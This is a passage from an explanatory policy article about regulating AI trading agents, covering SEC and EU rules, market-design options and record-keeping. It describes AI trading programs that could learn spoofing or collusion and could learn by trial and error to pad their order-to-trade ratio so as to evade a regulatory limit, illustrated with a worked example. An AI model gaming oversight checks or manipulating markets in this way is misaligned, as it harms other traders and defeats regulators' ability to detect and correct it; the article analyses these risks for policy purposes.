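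The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to return to the subject. About 15 months later, Robinhood announced agents built into its own app. If a broker trained such an agent partly on trading revenue, the conflict of interest would be more serious, because the agent could place the unnecessary trades itself.

The EU has dealt with one source of this conflict more directly, by banning brokers from accepting payments for where they send retail customers' orders. The last national exemptions ended in June 2026. The ban applies whatever technology a broker uses, but it leaves other incentives, such as commissions, in place. For chatbots that give investment tips outside the regulated industry, the AFM suggests standard warnings. The SEC considered that kind of remedy too weak for brokers' own systems.

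### Firm, model, order or market?

These approaches differ mainly in what they regulate, which determines how well they cope with learning:

| What the rule regulates | Example | Most useful against | When the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | A named sponsor for every agent | Owners who disclaim responsibility | The same firm stays responsible |
| The model | Retesting after retraining | Strategies that a test can reveal | The firm has to test again |
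| The order | Credit and size limits | Errors and excessive risk | The limits still apply |
| The market's design | Batch auctions | Profits that depend on speed | The program may find a way round |

Changing the market's design has the advantage that nobody needs to inspect the program or prove what its owner intended. But a learning program treats a new market rule as one more thing to adapt to. EU exchanges, for example, have to limit how much traders order relative to how much they trade. By volume, the measure is

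ratio = (shares ordered / shares traded) − 1

Say a spoofer buys 100 shares, places its 5,000-share order five times as the price rises, and sells the 100 shares. It has ordered 25,200 shares and traded 200, so its ratio is 125. An honest market maker that cancels 98% of its volume has a ratio of 49. The spoofer would exceed a limit of 100, but the market maker would not. If the spoofer trades another 200 shares with orders that fill completely, however, its ratio falls to 62.5. A program that was penalized for exceeding the limit could learn by trial and error to add those trades.

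Regulators could also require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time. In 2012 the European Parliament voted for a minimum of half a second, which would have made spoofing much riskier. It would also have left honest market makers more exposed to latency arbitrage, so they would probably have quoted wider spreads. The EU dropped the idea from the final law.

### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

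The main argument for waiting is that the evidence of learned manipulation and collusion comes from simulations. No regulator has published a case in which a program learned on its own to manipulate a real market. Rules written too soon can also cover the wrong things, as the SEC's did when they included spreadsheets. And testing and record-keeping cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, so heavy requirements could leave trading to fewer firms with more similar models, a danger the AFM itself warns about.

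Some in the industry think regulators should speed up AI instead. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, told a committee advising the CFTC that letting AI companies release their newest models sooner would reduce risks to markets, including hacking, John Lothian News reports. Better models might well help firms defend themselves, but that is little evidence of how the models would behave if given a trading account and a profit target.

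The AFM wants clear accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale, while the rules are still fairly easy to change. Waiting also works badly when the harm is hard to see. A trader who loses a few dollars to a false order rarely finds out, and a program that trades less aggressively than it would under competition leaves no suspicious orders. If only the program's owner can tell that it has learned something harmful, a lack of public cases is weak evidence that no harm is being done.

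Better records would help here and cost much less than licensing every model. EU firms already have to identify the algorithm behind an order in their records, so regulators there can link a suspicious pattern to a particular program. If the records also gave the program's version and the date it last retrained, an investigator could check whether the pattern began with a retraining. For fast programs that learn after every trade, firms could, for example, save a copy of the program at the end of each day instead.
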